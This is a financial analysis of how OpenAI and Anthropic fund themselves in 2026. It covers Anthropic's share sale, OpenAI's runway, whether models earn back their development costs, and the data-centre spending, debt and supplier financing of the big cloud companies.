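
Reports of how much Anthropic raised in November range from $81bn to nearly $120bn because they count different parts of the sale. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, worth $81.3bn. Its banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, which took the public offering to $93.5bn. About $2bn of that went to selling shareholders and $91.6bn to the company. Anthropic (2026) also sold $26.0bn of shares privately at the same price, alongside the offering. The two sales totalled $119.5bn, of which Anthropic received $117.6bn before fees. Reports of "more than $100bn" probably add the private sale to the first $81.3bn.

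The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. All of them sell chips, memory or cloud computing to the AI industry, so this part of the sale can be criticised as circular, like Nvidia's stake in OpenAI. But most of the $119.5bn came from the public offering, where investors bought shares during a slump at a valuation of $1.5tn. Early expectations had been closer to $2tn. By early December the market value had slipped to $1.4tn.

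OpenAI was asking investors for much less and struggling to get it. It cut its target from $30bn to $20bn and its proposed valuation from at least $1.4tn to $1.25tn, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). It then gave investors more time to decide. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who reported finding no wealthy clients interested in the round. Investors also complained that they could not see enough of the company's finances.

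OpenAI has postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that, unless market sentiment improves, it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25tn. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic complained that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

The full $20bn would cover only a little over five months of burn at the 2026 rate. Yet at a valuation of $1.25tn, OpenAI's owners would give up only 1.6% of the company to raise it. Even at $500bn, OpenAI could raise $75bn by giving up about 15%. Its trouble in the autumn therefore looks more like investors resisting the price than refusing to fund it at all. A much lower price would still hurt, because it would make shares less attractive as pay and might frighten suppliers who are counting on years of payments.

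### OpenAI's runway

A company's runway in years is its cash divided by its yearly burn. OpenAI's cash balance is not public, but its fundraising allows a rough estimate. If all of the $122bn from March and the $11bn from the autumn has arrived as cash, and OpenAI burns $45bn in 2026, it will end the year with $88bn, plus whatever it had at the start. At the $40bn burn it expects for 2027, $88bn would last 26 months.

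But OpenAI expects its burn to rise above $40bn a year. In the July presentation it projected burning $278bn from 2026 to 2030, Dina reports. After $45bn in 2026 and $40bn in 2027, that leaves $193bn for the last three years, an average of $64bn a year. On this path the $88bn would run out around September 2028. The July total may already be too low, given how far spending in 2026 has overshot the earlier forecast.

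How much cash OpenAI burns depends heavily on sales. It expects revenue to triple from $35bn in 2026 to $105bn in 2027. With a burn of $40bn, that implies spending of $145bn. If spending stays the same but revenue only doubles to $70bn, the burn is $75bn. If the revenue run-rate stays at its September level, revenue is $50bn and the burn is $95bn.

| Revenue in 2027 | Burn in 2027 | Left of the $88bn at the end of 2027 | Money runs out |
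|---|---|---|---|
| $105bn | $40bn | $48bn | September 2028 |
| $70bn | $75bn | $13bn | March 2028 |
| $50bn | $95bn | nothing | December 2027 |

The first row is based on a burn of $64bn in 2028, and the second on a burn that stays at $75bn. Every $10bn that OpenAI held at the start of 2026 would delay these dates by five to eight weeks, and new fundraising or borrowing would delay them further.

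Tripling revenue would be hard. If the run-rate starts 2027 at $50bn and grows by the same percentage each month, it has to reach about $190bn by December for the year's revenue to total $105bn. Even the doubling case requires the run-rate to reach about $95bn.

If sales fell short of forecasts, OpenAI would generate fewer tokens and some of its costs would fall. If each dollar of missing revenue cut inference costs by 40 cents, OpenAI would burn $61bn instead of $75bn in a year with $70bn of revenue. But it only saves that money on chips it can stop renting. If it has to pay for the chips anyway, its best option is to use the idle ones for research.

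### Anthropic's payments against its revenue

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $67.8bn of revenue over a full year, less than the $70.7bn of payments it has due by the end of September 2027. Another $381bn falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $117bn a year.

The company says it earns more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. To keep earning two dollars per dollar spent while paying $117bn a year, it would need annual revenue of about $235bn, three and a half times the third-quarter rate. Growth of 10% a quarter would get it there by the end of 2029. That is much slower than its recent growth of 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, though it would be fast for most companies this size.

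Anthropic might just avoid running out of money even if its revenue stopped growing. Adding the proceeds of the share sale to the $146.6bn of cash and credit it had in September gives about $264bn. Suppose revenue stays at $67.8bn a year, Anthropic pays its commitments on schedule, and everything else costs $20bn a year. (Staff, sales, marketing and partnerships cost about $13bn a year at the first-half rate.) It would have about $16bn left at the end of 2030, after which its contracted payments fall to an average of $30bn a year. If revenue halved instead, the money would run out in the autumn of 2029.

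This test is gentler than the one for OpenAI. It counts only the payments Anthropic has already promised and assumes it buys no more compute, while the OpenAI calculation includes all planned spending. It also leaves out agreements with no fixed price and assumes Anthropic could still draw on its credit line in a crisis. Even so, the gap is large. OpenAI needs fast growth or new money within about a year to carry out its plans, while Anthropic could go several years without either.

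Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, so he thought it had about a 90% chance of doing better. This is a sensible way to avoid the bankruptcy he fears, but it depends on accurate forecasts, and a company whose revenue has grown twelvefold in a year has little experience to help it estimate how low growth could fall.

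### Mallaby's deadline and HSBC's gap

In January 2026, Mallaby bet that OpenAI would run out of money within eighteen months, or by about July 2027. Two months later, investors agreed to put in $122bn. Even if OpenAI's revenue stalls at $50bn, it would still have about $40bn in July 2027, by the estimate above. It would run out by then only if something went wrong that the forecasts leave out, such as large debts coming due or suppliers demanding payment in advance. Mallaby's reasoning has held up better than his date. OpenAI's revenue still doesn't cover its costs, and by the company's own forecast it won't in 2027 even if it triples.

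In November 2025, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207bn short by 2030. In the roughly one year since, OpenAI has raised about $133bn, nearly two-thirds of that amount. But OpenAI itself projects that it will burn $278bn by 2030, so HSBC's estimate of how much money it would need seems about right, or perhaps too low. HSBC did not predict whether investors would provide the money.

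If OpenAI burns $278bn and has already raised $133bn of that, it needs another $145bn by the end of 2030, less the cash it had at the start of 2026. That is about $36bn a year, far below Zitron's estimate of $100bn to $200bn nearly every year. The figures differ mainly because OpenAI expects sales to pay for most of its compute. If it spends $856bn on compute and burns $278bn, its revenue over the five years must cover the remaining $578bn plus all its other costs. OpenAI forecasts $140bn of revenue for 2026 and 2027 combined, which leaves at least $438bn for the next three years. If revenue in those three years is half that and OpenAI still buys all the compute, the amount it needs each year comes close to Zitron's lower figure.

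### What the labs could cut, renegotiate, borrow or sell

OpenAI would cut its planned spending well before its cash ran out, although a runway calculation assumes it wouldn't. It could cut a lot and still grow, because its forecasts imply that spending will rise from $80bn in 2026 to $145bn in 2027. If revenue only doubled, OpenAI could hold its burn to $40bn by spending $110bn, which would still be over a third more than in 2026. The easiest things to cut are new orders for compute, hiring and experiments. Those cuts would slow research at a time when customers can move to whichever lab has the better model.

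How much OpenAI can cut depends on its contracts, and the labs have more bargaining power than the contract totals suggest. A supplier that has built a data centre for one enormous customer may prefer a delay or a lower rent to an empty building. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which would make a replacement tenant harder to find. But many suppliers have to repay their own lenders, which limits how long they can wait. Anthropic also has some room to cut, because $213.8bn of its agreements are conditional or terminable. Only about $4.3bn of that is due in the first twelve months, though, so ending those agreements would do little to relieve an immediate cash crisis.

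Both companies plan to borrow. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its debt expensive. If it borrowed $50bn at 10% interest, the loan would cover about eight months of its 2027 burn of $75bn in the doubling case, and it would owe $5bn a year in interest. Anthropic can borrow more easily because it has published its accounts and holds a great deal of cash, but heavy borrowing would add interest payments to its existing fixed costs.

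When borrowing becomes too expensive, a lab can sell shares at a lower price or sell itself. It can also rent out its chips, as Elon Musk's SpaceX does. SpaceX now owns xAI, the maker of Grok, so how long xAI's money lasts depends on SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75bn in its IPO in June, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share* (2026), and also has rockets and satellites to sell. It rents computing capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, for $1.25bn a month ($15bn a year) until May 2029, according to the investor site inter.capital.

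## Do AI models earn back what they cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic would depend much less on investors if each model paid for itself and for its successor. A lab can make money on every customer, because its tokens sell for more than they cost to generate, and still lose money on the model, because a rival brings out a better one before sales have repaid its development. For a single model:

lifetime profit = revenue − inference cost − development cost

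Suppose Northlight, a fictional lab, spends $600m developing a model that brings in $100m a month and costs $40m a month to run. That leaves $60m a month, so Northlight needs ten months to recover the development cost. If a rival takes its customers after six months, Northlight loses $240m on the model, even though its gross margin was 60%.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic took in $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that it spent $2.4bn serving tokens to customers and $9.7bn on research and development, which leaves $4.2bn.

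Serving customers clearly makes money. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the company's margin after inference costs at 85%, or 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. A year ago the margin was only about 12%. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16bn, and the cost of serving customers must have been about $1.0bn, given that it has since risen by 135%. Anthropic has kept about 91 cents of each dollar of revenue added since then.

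Before the filing, outside estimates were much lower. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. According to DeLong, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the inference margin had risen from 38% to over 70% within a year. SemiAnalysis attributes the improvement to better chips, software and models. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese report on the firm's discussion of the filing, inference revenue per megawatt of data-centre power rose from about $16m to more than $60m in a year.

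But the $4.2bn left over excludes sales, marketing and administration, so it is not a lifetime profit. Those cost another $4.9bn and turned the surplus into an operating loss of $0.7bn. Kahn also describes the $9.7bn research line as computing and infrastructure costs, which can't be right, because Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the half was $8.945bn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If all of the $2.4bn went on compute, research used at most $6.5bn of compute, so at least $3.2bn of the research line must be pay and other costs.

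Comparing sales with research spending in the same period also mismatches the timing, because much of the research in early 2026 went into models that customers could not yet buy. Anthropic had paid in 2025 for much of the development of the models it was selling. Its compute bill for 2025 was about $7.4bn, judging by the nine-month figure in Sacra's *Anthropic* and the fourth-quarter ratio of revenue to compute in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9bn of revenue left after paying for inference. Even if we count all of its 2025 compute as development, that is nearly twice the bill. The remaining $6.5bn had to cover researchers' pay and the cost of selling.

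More recent models did about as well. 许 reports that models released since April brought in around 80% of third-quarter revenue, which is about $13.6bn. Even if those models had used up the entire $9.7bn spent on research in the first half, they would have repaid it in one quarter with an inference margin of at least 71%. Anthropic's margin may have fallen below 85% that quarter because it was paying more for compute, but it would have had to fall much further to drop below 71%.

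### OpenAI, its free users and Microsoft

OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025 as its inference costs quadrupled to $8.4bn, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*.

The main reason is that most people use ChatGPT for free. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5bn serving paying users in 2025, and estimate that it spent about $4bn serving free ones. Its revenue was $13.07bn, so it kept about 66 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving paying users. OpenAI can treat free users as a form of marketing, and it will show ads to some of them, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in $2bn to $15bn a year. Until free users bring in revenue, paying customers and investors have to cover the cost of serving them.

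The same analysis estimates the profit on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025. The leaked financial figures aren't broken down by model, so the estimate covers everything OpenAI sold in those four months.

| | GPT-5 period |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn |
| Inference, including free users | −$4bn |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | −$5bn |
| Result | −$3bn |

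GPT-5 earned about $0.5bn a month after inference costs, so it needed ten months to repay $5bn but had only four. Even with a 45% gross margin, the top of the estimated range, it would have earned $2.7bn in that time. Staff, marketing and administration outside research cost about another $1.7bn.

OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2bn for the period. Sevilla and colleagues leave this out of their margins because it splits proceeds between two partners and has little to do with the economics of AI models. That is reasonable if the question is whether models can earn back their costs, but OpenAI still has to pay Microsoft. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's $34bn of total costs went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a shareholder, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

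The result depends heavily on what counts as development. If we count only GPT-5's final training run, and it cost a tenth of the $5bn, in line with OpenAI's spending in 2024, the model made a profit of $1.5bn. But a lab needs experiments to decide what to put into the final run, so over several generations sales have to cover all the research. Some of the work behind GPT-5 will also improve later models, though, so charging all of it to GPT-5 somewhat overstates that model's cost.

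More recent leaks don't suggest that OpenAI has caught up. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $12.1bn on training and cost of revenue but took in $5.7bn, according to figures from The Information that Zitron relays. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent about $3.4bn on compute and took in $4.7bn.

### "Each model pays for itself"

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both argue that their models are profitable and that losses come from building the next, bigger model. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose each model earns k times its development cost after inference, and each successor costs g times as much to develop. In a year when the lab sells one model and builds the next, its result before other costs is

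(k − g) × development cost of the current model

If a $1bn model earns $2bn (k = 2) and its successor costs $10bn (g = 10), the lab loses $8bn that year, even though the model earned twice what it cost. If the successor costs only $2bn, the lab breaks even. If it costs $1bn, the same as the current model, the lab makes $1bn.

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point in terms of compute. With a gross margin of 50%, a lab that uses half of its compute to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it can use for research. But suppose the lab will need three times as much compute next year, half of it to serve customers, and wants to use that same amount for research this year. The research alone would take 1.5 times all the compute the lab has today, so it would have to raise money.

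The defence works only if k is above 1, meaning that a model earns back more than it cost. That was probably true of Anthropic's recent models, since six months of sales repaid the 2025 compute bill nearly twice. But k was only 0.4 for GPT-5 on Epoch's figures, so OpenAI would have lost money even if the successor had cost no more than GPT-5.

How long a model stays competitive matters as much as its margin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates very fast. Dubach adds that a $10 billion model may never earn twice its cost if a free alternative matches it six months later.

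The defence also assumes that a lab could stop building bigger models and collect the profits, which one lab acting alone probably couldn't do for long. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own development. Customers also switch to newer models quickly, as the 80% of revenue from models released since April shows. Many of them only replaced an older Claude model with a newer one and would presumably have kept the older one for a while if there had been no new Claude, but they could also have switched to a new GPT.

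If all the labs slowed down together, each model would stay competitive for longer. GPT-5 would have repaid its $5bn if it had kept earning at the same rate for ten months. So if the whole industry ran short of money, individual models could become more profitable, but a lab that ran short alone would probably lose customers.

### Did a discount from Musk produce Anthropic's profit?

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter of 2026. Zitron argues that the profit was possible only because Elon Musk's SpaceX discounted Anthropic's compute in May and June.

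He makes this argument without giving a figure for the discount. Two months at the full price of $1.25bn a month would cost $2.5bn. Without the discount, Anthropic would have made an operating loss if the discount was worth more than $974m, or 39% of the full price. A discount that large is quite possible for the first months of a big contract.

Anthropic's third-quarter results partly support Zitron's argument, because the $5.0bn spent on short-term compute helped push the company back into an operating loss. The SpaceX contract may well count as short-term, since Cape Fear Advisors says either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice. At full price, it would account for $3.75bn of the $5.0bn. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the same quarter.

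But without the $2.0bn charge for matching donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn in a quarter that the discount Zitron cites did not cover. Nolan notes that adjusted profit rose slightly. Revenue was also much higher by then, so we can't infer whether the second quarter would have been profitable at full price. However, revenue per dollar of compute had started improving before May, rising from under $0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 to about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026.

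Zitron may therefore be right about the second quarter, but Anthropic would still make money on its customers without the discount. If we add the entire $2.5bn to the cost of serving them in the first half, the inference margin is still 70%.

### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. This is gross reporting. When Microsoft sells a dollar's worth of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. This is net reporting, and accounting rules allow both. (It is separate from the 20% of its own revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft.)

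Gross reporting makes Anthropic look larger without changing its profit. Nearly half of its revenue comes from sales through cloud providers. If they keep 20 cents of each dollar of those sales, net reporting would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0bn to about $15.3bn. They could keep more, but not as much as 80 cents, because that would have come to about $6.5bn in the first half, when all of Anthropic's costs outside research and serving customers were only $4.9bn. If that whole $4.9bn had gone to the cloud providers, their share would have been about 60 cents, and third-quarter net revenue would have been about $12bn. Anthropic would still be ahead of OpenAI's $10bn, though possibly by much less than the 70% lead in reported revenue.

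This adjustment also lowers the 85% margin. If cloud providers keep 20 cents of each dollar on half of all sales, Anthropic has about 75 cents of each dollar left overall after paying them and running the models.

### When a price cut pays

Nicolas (2026) reports in *The moat is moot* that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year by one estimate and thirteenfold by another. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024.

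If a lab cuts its price by a fraction d, its revenue rises only if use grows by more than d / (1 − d). Use must grow by 25% to offset a 20% cut, double to offset a 50% cut, and increase tenfold to offset a 90% cut. Profit is harder to protect, because the extra tokens cost money to generate. Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens, pays $2 to generate them, and halves its price. Its margin falls from $8 to $3 per million tokens, so it must sell about 2.7 times as many tokens to make the same profit.

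| Use after the price cut | Revenue | Inference cost | Left after inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1,000m | $200m | $800m |
| 1.5 times | $750m | $300m | $450m |
| 2 times | $1,000m | $400m | $600m |
| 2.5 times | $1,250m | $500m | $750m |
| 3 times | $1,500m | $600m | $900m |

If use rises to 2.5 times its earlier level, Northlight reports revenue growth of 25% but has less money for research than before. Use would have to reach 2.67 times that level for Northlight to have $800m for research again. If better chips and software also halve its cost per token, doubling use is enough.

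Anthropic has so far avoided this problem by a wide margin. It lost $600m to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter, only 5% of second-quarter revenue. Revenue still rose by $5.4bn, so higher use must have added about $6.0bn. But compute costs, including research compute, rose by $4.3bn over the same three months, leaving only about a fifth of the extra revenue. Nobody can tell how much of the extra use came from the lower prices.

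Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down because any cloud company can offer them without paying to develop them. Dubach reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests at $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Claude. Replacing a model in daily work is harder than matching it on selected tests, but some companies are doing so. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. American hosts now offer the newer Kimi K3 and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes one reason to avoid a Chinese model.

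Nicolas accepts that individual models are commodities but argues that a lab can still profit if it stays ahead. Anthropic's prices fit this view. According to Sacra, the company charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, so customers with the hardest tasks pay five times as much per input token as those who choose Sonnet. But a lab can charge such a premium only while it keeps paying for new models.

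OpenAI is also competing on price. In mid-August its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Cheap models do better when ranked by tokens than by dollars spent. Still, analysts at SemiAnalysis think OpenAI could be stuck competing on price for a long time if it can't regain the lead in quality, which would make it harder to earn back the cost of its next model.

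### How much more customers will spend

Spending per customer has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Spending by Anthropic's existing customers is growing ninefold a year, up from fivefold in the first quarter of 2026, according to 许. Customers who spend over $100,000 a year supply 74% of revenue, and their number rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months.

Anthropic has also become somewhat less dependent on its five largest customers, who supplied 21% of its revenue in the third quarter, compared with about 25% over the first nine months. Large customers can still leave abruptly, sometimes because Anthropic has started competing with them. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Anthropic may also have to turn some customers away, since it estimates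 that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) points out that AI companies can become profitable only if customers' total spending keeps rising, however cheap each token gets. Some customers are already unhappy with their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in June Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", and that a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain found that the value expected from AI had not arrived.

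Companies still have room to spend more on AI models. For Anthropic's customers in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, its models make up less than 0.1% of total costs on average. Two more years of ninefold annual growth could take that share to about 8%, but few companies would pay that much unless the models clearly saved them money or increased their sales.

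## Who pays for the data centres, and how much is borrowed?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so others must pay for the buildings and chips long before the rent covers the cost. Most of that money comes from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, although Meta builds mainly for its own use. For years the four largest of these companies could pay for their data centres with cash from advertising, shopping and software, but by the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft could still do so.

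Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan $720bn to $740bn of capital expenditure for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Reports of "more than $740bn" are consistent with the companies' July plans, which totalled up to $745bn. Microsoft has since cut its plan by $5bn because outside suppliers delivered data centres late, and Meta has raised the bottom of its range by $5bn. The four companies spent over $210bn in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

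The table gives billions of dollars, from the companies' latest quarterly reports.

| | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Capital expenditure in the quarter | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 220 | 77.3 | 42.4 | −33.5 | 48.1 of new long-term debt |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 28.7 of new notes |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 | — |
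| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | — | +18.6 | — |
| Oracle | 90–95 (year to May 2027) | 28.5 | 23.1 | −5.4 | 125 in total |

A dash does not mean zero. Oracle's quarter ended on 31 August, and its operating cash flow is calculated from the figures on either side of it. Amazon's free cash flow includes $1.4bn from equipment sales and incentives.

Amazon has by far the largest shortfall. In the twelve months to September, it spent $42.4bn more than the $168.3bn its operations brought in, even though that income was 29% higher than the year before (Amazon, 2026). It borrowed most of the difference. Long-term debt rose from $65.6bn at the end of 2025 to $173.1bn nine months later, while cash fell from $86.8bn to $55.8bn, according to 董 in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. 董 also doubts that Amazon will keep to its plan to spend $220bn in 2026. It had already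 spent about $172bn by September, so it would have to cut spending by more than a third in the last quarter, even though its chief executive says demand exceeds supply.

Alphabet's shortfall is partly temporary. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that unsold stock, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4bn of cash in the quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8bn. Some of the stock is probably AI chips that Google now sells to other companies. Over twelve months, Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive, at $19.7bn. But the company expects capital expenditure to rise from about $200bn in 2026 to $300bn in 2027, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Its operations brought in about $180bn of cash over the past year. If that grew by another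 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet would still be about $100bn short of covering its 2027 capital expenditure.

Oracle is the weakest of the five. It has less cash than its rivals, a lower credit rating and $125bn of debt, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). That debt equals almost seven years of profit at the latest quarterly rate, compared with about two years for Amazon. Oracle's operating cash flow of $23.1bn was five times its profit, which suggests customers paid for some computing in advance. Oracle has been asking new AI customers to prepay or bring their own chips. It expects its net cash outlay to stay below $70bn this year, although total capital expenditure will exceed $90bn, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a report on the company's September call with analysts.

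The gaps will probably last. The credit-rating agency S&P expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029 (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Melissa Otto, an analyst at another part of S&P, forecasts that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure will nearly double from $404bn in 2025 to $790bn in 2026, then reach $1.2tn in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

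### A data centre on another company's books

Published debt figures leave out some of what these companies will have to pay. Amazon's $173.1bn, for example, excludes an $8bn special-purpose vehicle for buying Nvidia chips. A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up for a single deal. It borrows in its own name, and the loan stays off the technology company's balance sheet if that company doesn't control the vehicle.

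In October 2025, Meta announced a deal of this kind with Blue Owl, an American investment firm, for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana.

1. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl form a separate company to own the campus. The funds hold 80% of it and Meta holds 20%.
2. Blue Owl's side borrows about $27bn by selling bonds that mature in 2049. The bond manager Pimco bought about $18bn of them.
3. The money pays for the buildings and for long-lived equipment such as power and cooling.
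4. Meta rents the whole campus, for four years at first, with options to extend. Its rent pays the interest and gradually repays the bonds.
5. Meta promises that if it leaves within the first sixteen years, it will make up some of the loss in the campus's value, up to a limit.

Lenders accept this because they are relying on Meta's ability to pay the rent and on the guarantee, which makes it expensive for Meta to leave early. Meta gets a campus without showing $27bn of debt on its balance sheet, and it can still leave after four years.

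Meta pays for that option through higher rent. The Hyperion bonds carried interest of 6.58%, about 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt. Meta's ordinary 40-year bonds, sold later the same month, paid about 1.1 points more than government debt. On $27bn, the difference between the two comes to roughly $300m a year.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta leaves after eight years, when $20bn of the debt is outstanding and the campus would sell for only $12bn. If the guarantee covers the whole $8bn gap, Meta pays it and the bondholders are repaid in full. If the guarantee is capped at $6bn, it and the sale together raise $18bn, so Blue Owl's investors lose their entire stake and the bondholders lose $2bn. The guarantee ends after the sixteenth year, and from then on investors and bondholders bear any loss in the campus's value.

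So most of the risk in such a deal stays with the tenant as long as it can pay. That makes Hyperion fairly safe for its lenders. A similar campus for OpenAI would be much riskier, because OpenAI's guarantee would be worth a lot less. Lenders to projects like that usually want a financially stronger company between themselves and the lab.

Debt figures also leave out contracts for future purchases. Alphabet has $1.08tn of commitments that run past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than Anthropic has promised, but Alphabet has far more income to pay with.

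### When a supplier funds its customer

Amazon paid OpenAI $35bn of the $50bn it had promised during the third quarter. OpenAI also rents computers from Amazon, which lists it among the customers that signed new cloud agreements in the latest quarter. Critics call such deals circular financing.

Free cash flow makes Amazon's arrangement with OpenAI look better than it is. Buying shares doesn't count as capital expenditure, so Amazon's shortfall of $33.5bn for the quarter leaves out the $35bn it spent on OpenAI shares. Including that roughly doubles the outflow to $68.5bn. But when OpenAI pays its cloud bill, the payment counts as revenue and raises Amazon's free cash flow. If Amazon invests a dollar in OpenAI and OpenAI spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's free cash flow therefore rises even though it has no more cash than before.

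Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases. A tractor maker may let a farmer pay after the harvest, and the loan is sound if the harvest brings in enough to repay it. For a lab, the equivalent of the harvest is revenue from customers, which covered only about 43% of OpenAI's spending in the third quarter. The rest has to come from investors such as Amazon.

Whether Amazon's investment inflates demand depends on OpenAI's revenue. If that revenue triples in 2027, as the company forecasts, paying users will cover far more of the bill, and Amazon will have provided ordinary supplier credit to a fast-growing customer. If OpenAI's sales stall, some of Amazon's cloud growth will have been paid for with Amazon's own money. Amazon's cloud revenue was about $13bn higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. If OpenAI spent the whole $35bn on Amazon's computers within a year, it would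 supply almost $9bn a quarter, or two-thirds of that growth. The real share must be much smaller, because OpenAI also has to pay Microsoft, Oracle and its own staff.

By the same measure, Anthropic's customers covered about 97% of its spending in the third quarter. The seven suppliers that bought $26bn of its shares in November were also funding their own customer, but Anthropic could have paid nearly all its current bills without them. This circular funding matters more for Anthropic's future orders, because its contracts require much more revenue than it has now.

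These stakes also affect suppliers' profits. Amazon had an operating profit of $27.5bn in the second quarter and another $53.4bn of pre-tax income that came mainly from the rising value of its investments in Anthropic. If a lab gets into trouble, its suppliers have to write down their stakes in it just as they lose its orders.

### If OpenAI stopped paying

Oracle depends on OpenAI more than any other large company does. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300bn of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reports that Oracle has $664bn of signed business, and the OpenAI contract makes up about 45% of that if it is still the same size. The contract would bring in about $60bn a year, while Oracle expects total revenue of at least $90bn in its current financial year.

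The best-known part of the arrangement is a campus in Abilene, Texas. According to *Concentration Risk* (Zitron, 2026), a company called Crusoe is building it for Oracle, which leases it and provides the computing to OpenAI. Oracle says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there. Zitron's sources said in early September that at most four of the eight buildings were functional. Two days later, Oracle's management said the company had delivered six. Both could be right if some delivered buildings were not yet running.

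Abilene's landlords and their lenders depend on Oracle for the rent, and Oracle depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent on the buildings and the interest on its debt. It would try to find other customers for the chips, which looked easy in September. 龙 reports that 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips were in use and that customers had renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher, even though most of those chips were at least four years old. But by early December, rental rates were reportedly falling, and a collapse of OpenAI would put an enormous number of chips on the market at once.

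If Oracle managed to rent out everything OpenAI had ordered, but at 60% of the price, it would lose $24bn a year in revenue, more than its annual profit at the latest quarterly rate (about $19bn). Abilene's landlords would then have to worry about whether Oracle could pay its rent. Oracle's lenders might also demand higher interest on the new loans it needs to finish what it is building.

CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, is similarly exposed. By September 2025 it had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4bn, about 40% of its signed business at the time. It borrows against its chips and its customers' contracts. If OpenAI defaulted, CoreWeave's lenders would be left with OpenAI contracts that had lost their value and chips that would probably sell for less.

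SoftBank could lose money as a shareholder even if OpenAI never defaulted. It has invested more than $60bn in OpenAI, partly with borrowed money. If OpenAI sold new shares at a valuation of $500bn instead of $1.25tn, SoftBank's stake would lose 60% of its value, but SoftBank would still owe just as much.

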